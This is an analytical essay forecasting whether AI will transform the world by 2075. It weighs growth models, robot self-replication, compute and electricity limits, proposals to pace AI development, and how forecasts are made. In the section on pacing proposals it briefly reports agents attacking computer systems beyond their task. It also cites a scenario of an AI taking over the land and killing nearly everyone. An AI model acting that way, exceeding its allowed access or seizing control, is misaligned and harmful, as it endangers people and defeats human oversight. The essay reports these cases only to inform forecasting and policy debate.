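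Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) instead attributes the disagreement largely to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint on growth. The timing of automation matters much less for a forecast for 2075 than for one for 2040.

Other economists have made much lower forecasts over shorter periods. Jones and Tonetti report that in 2024 Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and estimated 0.7 points. After ten years, the first figure would make the economy at most 1% larger than it would otherwise have been, and the second about 7%, both far short of a 10. But both forecasts stop in the mid-2030s,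 so they provide little evidence about the effects of AI that could do most jobs in the 2050s.

### How much growth a level 10 would need

Small differences in growth become enormous over fifty years.

| Yearly growth | Output after fifty years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.7 times |
| 3% | 4.4 times |
| 5% | 11 times |
| 10% | 117 times |
| 30% | About 500,000 times |

Roodman's data give a rough idea of how fast output would have to grow to match past changes. Silver's precedent for a 10 is the last twelve thousand years or so, when world output rose about 46,000-fold. Matching that by 2075 would take average growth of about 24% a year. In the industrial era, which was about a level 9 change, output rose a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019. Repeating that in fifty years would take just under 10% a year. Growth of 3% a year would make the next half century prosperous but not unusual.

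Most of the 46,000-fold increase in total output came from population growth. Output per person rose only about 24-fold, and repeating that in fifty years would take growth of 6.6% a year, a much easier target. At σ = 0.5, if workers stayed in their current tasks, unlimited automation of 96% of tasks would be enough, whereas matching the increase in total output would require 99.998%. Which comparison is better depends on whether trillions of new robots should count as the equivalent of more people.

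Growth doesn't have to match any of these averages from the start. Output could grow at 3% a year until 2065, multiplying it by about 3.3, and then at 30% a year for ten years, multiplying it by almost 14. By 2075 it would be about 45 times today's level and still growing fast. That might be the beginning of a 10, though most of its effects would come later. Newman's three technologies could exist before output had risen much.

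A 10 might also come with a collapse. Newman's essay includes a chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in which one path for future output is a "benign singularity" and another ends in human extinction. Jones warns that weak links may make such dangers arrive sooner, because breaking one link can do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had automated most of the economy.

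### Measurements that would tell the models apart

We should be able to tell Jones and Tonetti's two futures apart fairly soon by the growth rate. In the faster one, growth exceeds 6% by 2030. American growth in 2026 is still about average, so the economy isn't yet on that path. Slow growth through the 2030s would be strong evidence against Bayesian Investor's forecast but much weaker evidence against Newman's, because growth could still speed up later.

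Growth rates are a poor guide to whether some tasks will always need people. In Jones and Tonetti's projection of past patterns, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether AI eventually does every task or never does the last 3%. If automation moves faster, income shares might distinguish the two paths earlier. Nearly all income goes to the owners of machines as full automation approaches, but if some tasks always need people, nearly all of it eventually goes to the people doing them. The owners' share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, which fits full automation slightly better, though factors other than automation could also have raised it.

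The share of spending that goes to work done by AI would help to measure σ. If σ is below 1, a task's share of spending falls as machines make its output abundant. It would support the weak-link view if AI did ten times as much legal, design and accounting work while that work's share of national spending shrank. If the share rose because customers wanted so much more of the work, σ would be above 1 for those tasks, and doing unlimited amounts of them could raise output without limit.

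The most informative evidence would come from the tasks that economists expect to be automated last. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If machines began doing such work cheaply and people accepted it, the remaining weak links might not limit growth for long.

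## Whether intelligent machines could remake the physical world in time

Even if AI could do every desk job, its drugs would still need testing and its robots would still need factories, power and ore. Newman's robots and new materials depend on this physical work, and so do most of the changes Silver would count as a 10. Estimates of how long the work would take run from a few years to more than fifty.

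### A century of progress in ten years

Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, has made the most detailed case that intelligent machines could remake the physical world quickly. Its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that once AI matches people at research, the world will probably see a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

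One argument starts from growth rates. The number of human researchers rises by about 4% a year. The amount of research AI can do rises about 25-fold a year, because each year models become roughly ten times as efficient and companies have two and a half times as many chips to run them on. If these rates continue, AI will do far more research than people soon after it catches up with them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse convert research effort into overall technological progress using the same kind of formula that economists apply to AI software. They assume that ideas get harder to find quite fast (λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4). Under that assumption, sustaining ten times the usual rate of progress for a decade takes about 600 times as much research effort by the end of it. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI doesn't speed up its own development, but AI research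 effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. According to the formula, that would produce more than 300 years of progress.

This leaves a lot of room for error, but the formula counts only thinking. When MacAskill and Moorhouse add laboratories and physical work, with a weight of 30%, the amount of thinking has to grow about 43% faster to have the same effect. That hardly changes their conclusion, because this version of the formula assumes that extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment.

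The result is very different if thinking is a poor substitute for equipment, as in weak-link models. If σ is 0.5 and laboratories keep growing at their usual pace, unlimited thinking has the same effect as multiplying research effort by only 3.3. In the same formula, that eventually puts technology about thirty years ahead of where it would have been, which is a large but one-time gain.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a scenario in which extra researchers mostly wait for experiments. Ten million times as much research effort then speeds up progress by a factor of about 13, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. After accounting for that, they concede that the case for a tenfold speedup "no longer seems clear".

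They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. AI could reanalyze old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into planning the rest. They add that progress is averaged across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply the whole century even if medicine made no progress. This last point does little to support Newman's claim, because advances in these fields may not change the physical world. When AI solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, for example, the solutions did not produce any robots.

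### What thinking can't hurry

Testing a drug in patients takes years, even when AI helped find it. Insilico Medicine found rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, with the help of AI. In September 2026 the company announced that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four more years if things go well. Doctors have to wait to see what happens to the patients' lungs, and a better model can't speed that up.

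Some delays come from institutions rather than biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, partly because the rules require 15 days' public notice. Governments could choose to shorten such delays.

Researchers can also test many drugs at once, even if each trial is slow. With enough patients and clinics, a thousand five-year trials still take five years, a tenth of Newman's fifty years. Slow tests delay progress more when each step depends on the result of the last. If every generation of a technology needs a five-year test before work on the next can start, there is time for only ten generations by 2075, however clever the designers are. A treatment meant to add twenty years to people's lives could take about that long to prove, unless researchers find an early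 sign that reliably predicts the result.

Scott Alexander considers a related objection in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Invention usually requires tinkering, with many people using one level of technology before anyone learns enough to reach the next. If each level takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence could get through a hundred levels in one year. Alexander answers that people discovered more between 2025 and 2026 than in the century from 4100 to 4000 BC, so the pace can rise by orders of magnitude. But tinkering needs people and workshops, and the modern world has vastly more of both than the ancient one. To repeat that acceleration, AI would need many more laboratories and machines as well as better ideas.

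A broader objection is that greater intelligence doesn't bring unlimited power. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a version of this view, and the psychologist Steven Pinker is a prominent skeptic of scenarios in which AI quickly overruns the planet. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) begins with a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone.

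This is a good objection to that timetable. Even if industry doubled every year, an extremely fast rate, it would grow by only 19% in three months. The objection is much weaker against Newman's claim, because building robots and factories doesn't take unlimited power. People already know how to do most of it, and the open question is how fast machines could do it without human help.

### Robots that build robots

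In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a feedback loop in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. They expect this loop to start later than the one in AI research and to run more slowly at first, because a company can immediately copy a newly trained model millions of times but would need years to make millions of robots.

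They divide the process into three stages.

Workers could wear cameras and microphones while AI tells them how to do each job better. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would double each worker's output, that better management would triple firms' output, and that former office workers taking manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Together these would raise physical output about tenfold. That is probably too high. Well-run firms are productive partly because their workers are, so the first two gains overlap.

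Once robots replace the workers, growth depends on how long the robots and factories take to double in number. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this doubling time in two ways.

The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion worth of buildings and equipment. If they had put all that value into more factories, they would have doubled their capacity in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management would cut this to a year or less.

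The second estimate is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself, assuming that it costs $100,000 and replaces a worker paid $40,000 a year. If it works three times as many hours as a person and is twice as productive, it does $240,000 worth of work a year and earns back its price in five months, so the number of robots could double in that time. But doubling that fast would mean building new factories within weeks, at enormous expense. Allowing for this raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and cheaper AI labor brings it back to about one year.

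The final estimate is about a year in the main text and "a few years" in the appendix. Both calculations assume that AI can already control a robot as well as people control their bodies.

The first calculation also leaves out the mines and power plants that manufacturers depend on. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, includes them in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by using government tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another. He finds that a fully automated economy with 2017 production methods could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

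Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, but an economy that built its own workers could reinvest most of its output. Binder assumes no new technology, so his result doesn't depend on how hard new ideas are to find.

Growth would be slower at first, because few of the necessary robots exist and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Binder expects the first doubling of the whole economy to take several years, and electricity generation to double in about four years and then again in two. He doubts that mining would hold growth back much, because it accounts for only about 1% of output. That small share is a good reason to think expensive ore wouldn't matter, but the years it can take to open a mine might still slow growth.

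Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double faster as manufacturers gain experience. They think it would have to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. The table uses a figure of three and shows how long ten doublings would take, enough to go from 5 million robots, about the number now in factories, to 5 billion.

| Time for the first doubling | Ten doublings at a constant pace | Ten doublings if the pace doubles after every third |
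|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 5 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 11 years |
| 5 years | 50 years | 27 years |
| 8 years | 80 years | 43 years |

The last row shows roughly today's pace. With a two-year doubling time and no speedup, robots could start replacing people as late as 2055 and still number 5 billion by 2075. So if robotics takes another thirty years, as Newman thinks it might, his deadline is tight but possible. With a five-year doubling time, robots would probably miss it by several years even with the speedup.

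**Machines become very small.** In the last stage, tiny machines would build almost anything, and their numbers might double in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this is physically possible because fruit flies can double within days, and they offer rats, which need about six weeks, as a more cautious comparison. But flies eat food that other organisms have already made, and they don't have to make computer chips. When Davidson and Hadshar extend their learning curves until robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, they get doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the curve. A doubling time of less than a second suggests that such curves don't hold over so long a range. Newman's claim doesn't need this stage, since ordinary factories would be enough.

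### Robots at the end of 2026

The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most are arms or similar machines that very reliably repeat a task someone has set up for them, but they couldn't run a factory alone.

General-purpose robots are much rarer, and estimates of their number vary. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI report by Denain and Rivière (2026), puts that year's production of all humanoids at about 16,000.

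Counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 differ even more. The market researcher Counterpoint found over 22,000 shipped worldwide (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*), while its rival IDC found nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, 2026, *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1*). A Chinese industry group counted more than 40,000 from China alone but didn't disclose its method (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). All these counts suggest very fast growth from a tiny base.

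Most of the robots are used for entertainment, research, education and data collection rather than ordinary jobs. Those uses took over 60% of shipments in Counterpoint's figures, while manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots for factories and warehouses combined. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said in Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) that carmakers were each testing fewer than 100 humanoids.

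In trials and demonstrations, humanoids pick items off conveyor belts, stack boxes, and sort and inspect parts. Binder adds that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. But most uses of humanoids are specialized and often need a person to operate the robot remotely, according to the federation's press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The release also finds no strong business case for humanoids yet, particularly in industry. Sales figures don't measure how often a robot finishes a job without help, which matters more than how many jobs it has tried.

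Price is becoming less of an obstacle. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500. Full-size industrial models cost much more. The Chinese company UBTECH earned about 820 million yuan from 1,079 of them in 2025, or a little over $100,000 each, including services. A $30,000 robot that could work day and night in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, by Binder's arithmetic. Companies aren't buying millions of humanoids even at $13,500, so the main obstacle must be the robots' limited abilities.

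Even if that problem were solved today, production would take years to catch up. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but Denain and Rivière find that similar projects outside China usually take two years or more. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak motion into the slow, strong motion of a joint. Current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year.

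Denain and Rivière imagine that demand for humanoid robots suddenly becomes enormous at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At 10 million a year, making a billion would take a century, so output would have to keep growing long after 2030. They leave out robots that help build robots, which is the case the doubling times apply to.

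### How much of the probability falls before 2075

Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He roughly estimates a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also estimates how long it would then take to develop an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that this takes under 2 years, 50% under 10 and 75% under 50.

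The two can be combined by assuming that dates and gaps are spread evenly within each of his ranges, that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and that half of the remaining chance of AGI falls between 2045 and 2075.

| When AGI arrives | Chance | Chance that the gap then ends by 2075 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | 25% | 74% |
| 2027 to 2034 | 25% | 72% |
| 2034 to 2045 | 25% | 66% |
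| After 2045, or never | 25% | 24% |

The last column averages 59%. The assumption about late AGI doesn't matter much, since the average would be 53% if none of that remaining chance fell before 2075 and 65% if all of it did.

The gap lowers the overall chance more than the date of AGI does. If AGI were certain to arrive in 2027, the chance would rise only to 74%, because Alexander gives a one-in-four chance that the gap lasts more than fifty years. If there were no gap, it would rise to 88%. So people who began to expect AGI sooner after METR's assessment of Anthropic have only limited reason to change their forecast for 2075.

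The chance of a 10 could be higher or lower than this 59%, depending on the definition. Mowshowitz's requires only superintelligence, which Alexander expects sooner, so 59% would be too low. For Newman and Silver it could be too high, because Alexander is forecasting AI that could transform technology if it had laboratories and factories, which somebody would have to provide. If providing them took ten years, the chance of finishing by 2075 would fall to 52%, and if it took twenty, to 45%. On the other hand, Newman's definition doesn't require a century of progress in one year. A century of progress in a decade might be enough, and Binder's factories could multiply without new technology.

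The inputs are one person's guesses, and Alexander calls at least one of his related estimates "a hand-wavey attempt". Still, the exercise shows that someone can expect AGI in the 2030s, take the physical obstacles seriously, and reach nearly even odds.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

Binder thinks robot hardware is already good enough and only the control is missing, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. Sanders concluded that the hardware is not good enough, because companies rarely hire cheap remote operators to run robots. Researchers could run the most useful test of robotics without better AI. They could have skilled operators use humanoids to do ordinary jobs for a month, and compare their output with that of people working by hand. If the operators came close, better AI should make robots useful soon. If they managed a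 third as much, the hands and motors would also need years of work.

The main measure of progress in autonomous robots is how many hours they work between human interventions in a building new to them. The next things to measure are how long the world's stock of robots takes to double and how much of the work of making them people still do. If the doubling time fell from eight years to two and machines were also making the gears, motors and chips, that would strongly support Davidson and Hadshar. If people were still making those parts, the supply of workers would eventually limit the growth.

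In science, the best measure is the time from an AI's proposal to a product that people use. If AI suggests a hundred times as many drugs and materials but barely more reach patients and factories, then testing is the bottleneck, and Alexander's longer gaps become more likely. If several fields that depend on slow experiments began to finish in three years what used to take fifteen, a century of progress in a decade or two would be much more plausible.

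## Whether progress will run short of resources or be stopped

Near the end of his essay Second Thoughts, Newman writes that his forecast "assumes that we don't stop the train". Progress could slow because money, chips or electricity run short, or halt because governments agree to stop it or a war cuts off the chip supply. If AI keeps growing as it has, some shortage is nearly certain within ten years. A halt is less likely but could weaken the fifty-year claim much more.

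### Why recent growth can't last

*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, an Epoch AI analysis by Luke Emberson, reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Sales of new chips, measured in computing power, have grown more slowly since a surge in 2023, at about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The stock can't grow faster than sales for long, so its growth should fall toward 2.5-fold a year.

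Even that rate soon becomes unaffordable. The price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, so buying 2.5 times as much computing each year means spending about 1.9 times as much. Starting from Newman's estimate of $500 billion for 2025, AI spending would pass $6 trillion in 2029, and by 2034 it would exceed the value of everything the world now produces in a year. Forecasters already expect less spending than this. At 1.9-fold annual growth, the total from 2025 to 2030 would be about $26 trillion, five times the McKinsey estimate that Newman cites.

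Electricity is a similar problem. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the power needed to train notable models doubles about every year. All the world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Enlit World reported in April 2026. If that total also doubled every year, it would match the world's present electricity generation after six years. The agency expects the total to double once by 2030, to about 1,000 terawatt-hours. Asianet Newsable's November report on the agency's forecast lists slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment among the obstacles.

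Neither money nor demand seems to be the tightest limit on AI progress yet. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's building plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

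If spending leveled off, cheaper chips alone would increase computing about 1.3-fold a year. A tenfold increase would then take eight years instead of two and a half.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect slower growth in training compute and staff to delay their own dates only a little. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first extended the pace of progress they had measured. This put the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for the slowdown moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The delay is small because their dates are so near. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s has to allow for many more years of slow growth.

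Progress needn't stop when training runs stop growing, though. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released a year earlier. They were very unsure of this, but if they were right, models had improved for a year without a much larger training run.

### A high chance now and a lower one later

If breakthroughs depend on how much computing researchers can use, the next several years are unusually promising. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would multiply computing about 1,500 times in eight years. If spending then leveled off and growth slowed to 1.3-fold a year, another 1,500-fold increase would take about 28 years. If each tenfold increase brought the same chance of a breakthrough, this slowdown would cut the yearly chance by about 70%. The chance could fall further if investors also paid for fewer researchers.

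Lifland and colleagues' August forecasts for an Automated Coder show how much the yearly chance might fall. Each forecaster gave the dates by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The table converts these dates into average yearly chances, assuming the milestone hasn't arrived yet.

| Forecaster | From the 10% date to the median | From the median to the 90% date |
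|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 51% | 49% |
| Halstead | 25% | 7% |
| Lifland | 20% | 4% |

Kokotajlo's chance barely falls, because his 90% date is April 2030, before most of the shortages would take effect. For the other two, the period after the shortages would take effect lasts decades.

Even if resources don't run short, the yearly chance of reaching AGI should decline with each year of failure, because failure suggests that AGI is hard. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy, with a 20% chance of success each year, or hard, with a 1% chance. The average chance of success in the first year is about 10%. After ten years without success, AGI is probably hard, and the average falls to 3%.

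The decline isn't certain. AI that greatly increased economic output would produce the money for more chips, and AI that did its own research could partly make up for slower growth in computing.

A simple illustration uses a 10% yearly chance for eight years, about as long as spending could keep up its recent growth, and 1.5% from then on. The event is a breakthrough that leads to a 10. The chance over fifty years is then

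1 − 0.90^8 × 0.985^42 = 77%

More than half of the total, 57 percentage points, falls in the first eight years.

### An investment crash

Newman's comparison of an AI crash to the dot-com crash works well if investors soon return. If AI spending were doubling every year, fell by half in one year and then resumed doubling, the industry would be two years behind its old path, which hardly matters in a forecast for 2075.

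The comparison is less reassuring if growth never resumes. After 2001 the web could spread over cables that telecom companies had already laid, and those cables lasted for decades. AI chips go out of date within several years, so a company that stops buying them soon falls behind. Suppose a crash after three years permanently cut the yearly chance from 10% to 1.5%. The chance over fifty years would fall substantially, from 77% to 64%, but Newman's claim would still be more likely than not.

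### War and the supply of chips

The most advanced chips come from very few places, so a major war could cut off the supply. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. If Taiwan's factories closed, existing chips would keep working, but most of the growth in AI computing power would end almost at once. At recent growth rates, about 70% of the world's total is less than a year old.

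Replacing many advanced chip factories during or after a war could easily take ten years. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. The ten-step estimate included delays of this kind, but most of them would end well before 2075. A nuclear war that destroyed the industrial economy, however, might leave no one able to rebuild.

### Proposals to slow down

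In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) covered it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later had 1,171. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they didn't yet ask for a slowdown.

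Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, then common standards and limits on the rate of progress among democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He said pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and thought that even an extra year or two for safety work would greatly reduce the risk.

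On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous models. It would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help improve its successors. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

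Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a different kind of limit the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Limits of this kind had already been a major topic at The Curve in October, according to Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*

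David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large laboratories can absorb the costs, while companies making small custom models can't. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks had preferred product liability to a system of approvals. Sacks's point about costs is a good reason to exempt small models, but a much weaker reason to oppose rules for training runs that only a few companies can afford. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability alone isn't enough.

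Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company that is winning the race. Amodei's November outline partly addresses this concern by giving the government the power to block models. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China, whose cooperation a worldwide halt would need, has called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

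Others think the proposals are far too weak. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. If China were determined to race, he would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

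He also estimated how much time Amodei's measures would gain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, applied throughout the takeoff | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of very wide ranges. In his model, the six-week training delay sets progress back by only two or three days, mainly because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A five-month delay could matter a great deal to people trying to make AI safe in 2027. If the yearly chance of reaching 10.0 were a constant 2%, that delay would lower the probability of reaching it by 2075 by about 0.3 percentage points.

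Governments have so far done less than any of these proposals would require. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. They also say that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely.

### What ten lost years would do

If the yearly chance is a constant 2%, the chance over fifty years is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If ten of those years have no chance at all, the total falls to 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. A delay matters less if the yearly chance starts high and then falls, because the eight high-chance years still happen before the deadline, and the ten years pushed past it have a 1.5% chance each.

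| What happens | 2% every year | 10% for eight years, then 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 64% | 77% |
| Ten-year halt, then as before | 55% | 73% |
| Thirty-year halt, then as before | 33% | 64% |
| Permanent halt after eight years | 15% | 57% |
| Permanent halt now | 0% | 0% |

Robots and factories would also take time to build after the breakthrough. If that took twenty years, the breakthrough would have to come within thirty years to meet the deadline. A ten-year halt would then lower the chance of it coming in time from 45% to 33% with a constant 2% annual chance, or from 69% to 64% with the falling annual chance. That is a larger loss, but it would still leave a substantial chance of a 10 by 2075.

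The right-hand column depends on the boom resuming where it left off. During a long halt, investors might lose interest, chip factories might close and researchers might change fields. If the eight good years never came back, a ten-year halt would lower the chance from 77% to 45%. But chips might also keep getting cheaper during the halt, so laboratories could restart with more computing power than they had before.

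### If a pause never ends

Nobody can guarantee that a pause will end on schedule. Biologists stopped some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules within about two years. But the US government banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force when President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. A ban on AI development that lasted as long would run past Newman's fifty-year deadline.

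With the falling yearly chance, a 5% risk that a ten-year halt never ended would lower the chance of a 10 by 2075 about as much as the delay itself, and a larger risk would lower it more. At a 25% risk, the chance would be 55%, or 42% with a constant 2% a year. The estimates would drop to even odds at a risk of about 32% with the falling yearly chance, but at only 10% with the constant one. So a temporary pause does little to weaken Newman's claim, but a forecast that includes a pause also needs an estimate of how likely it is to be permanent.

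A permanent halt would be hard to maintain. If computing keeps halving in price every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1 million in 25 years. Governments would then have to watch thousands of possible buyers, or restrict chipmaking too. A halt with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have only an 8% chance of lasting fifty years. But countries that had built a strong inspection system might keep it for generations, particularly if an AI disaster had led them to create it.

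The limit OpenAI proposes could become permanent in a different way. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, so the limit would stay if nobody ever developed good enough safeguards. A permanent limit would rule out a 10 as Mowshowitz defines it, but not necessarily as Newman does, since all three of his pillars might be possible below it.

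## How long-range AI forecasts are made and how they have scored

The yearly chances behind any estimate for 2075 come from someone's judgment about when AI will reach a milestone. People forecast these dates by surveying researchers, running panels and betting markets, extending trends, or writing scenarios. Most forecasts that have come due since 2025 underestimated the pace of progress, while the famous ones from the 1950s and 1960s greatly overestimated it. Very few forecasts of any kind have been properly scored more than twenty years after they were made.

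### Where the dates come from

A survey shows what a profession believes and how widely its members disagree, but not whether they are good at forecasting. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, which is a different skill from predicting AI's future.

A forecasting panel repeatedly asks the same people many questions that will soon have definite answers, so its organizers can keep score. A common method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that occurred scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and one who gave it 7% scores 0.86, which is far worse. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Because unlikely things sometimes happen, it takes dozens of settled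 questions to tell skill from luck, and the fifty-year claim will provide only one, in 2075.

Some forecasting questions never get a definite answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, was asked whether AI in 2030 would look most like a "rapid" progress scenario. Because the answer depends on judgment, panelists predicted how the panel itself would vote. The institute first reported their average answer of 23% as an ordinary probability, then corrected it after critics objected, according to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panelists would choose that scenario, and an expert could give that answer while being nearly certain that most would choose a slower one. Whether AI is a 10 also depends on judgment, because the Technological Richter Scale has no unit.

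Betting markets turn opinions into prices, but they work badly over fifty years. At 4% interest, a ticket that pays $100 in 2075 is worth about $15 today, even to someone who is certain of winning. If the event were an AI takeover, the winners might also be unable to collect their money. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts without betting, avoids the interest problem. According to Sarma and colleagues, its estimates of when AGI will arrive have moved from fifty years away to about five years from 2025, even for a definition that includes some robotics.

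Anyone can check the data behind an extrapolation, but the forecaster has to assume that the trend will continue and know which point on it corresponds to the milestone. Lifland and colleagues admit to "huge weaknesses" in both respects in their earlier forecasts from METR's task lengths, and they aren't sure that any finite task length would correspond to their coding milestone.

Scenario writers describe one possible future in detail, which forces them to explain how each event leads to the next. Readers can easily mistake the story's dates for the writers' median forecasts. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true, because the most likely year can still have a low probability.

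### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the best-known surveys. It questions researchers who have published at leading AI conferences.

| Year | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

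The first date barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years closer in a single year, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates, which is some evidence that enthusiasts were not more likely to reply.

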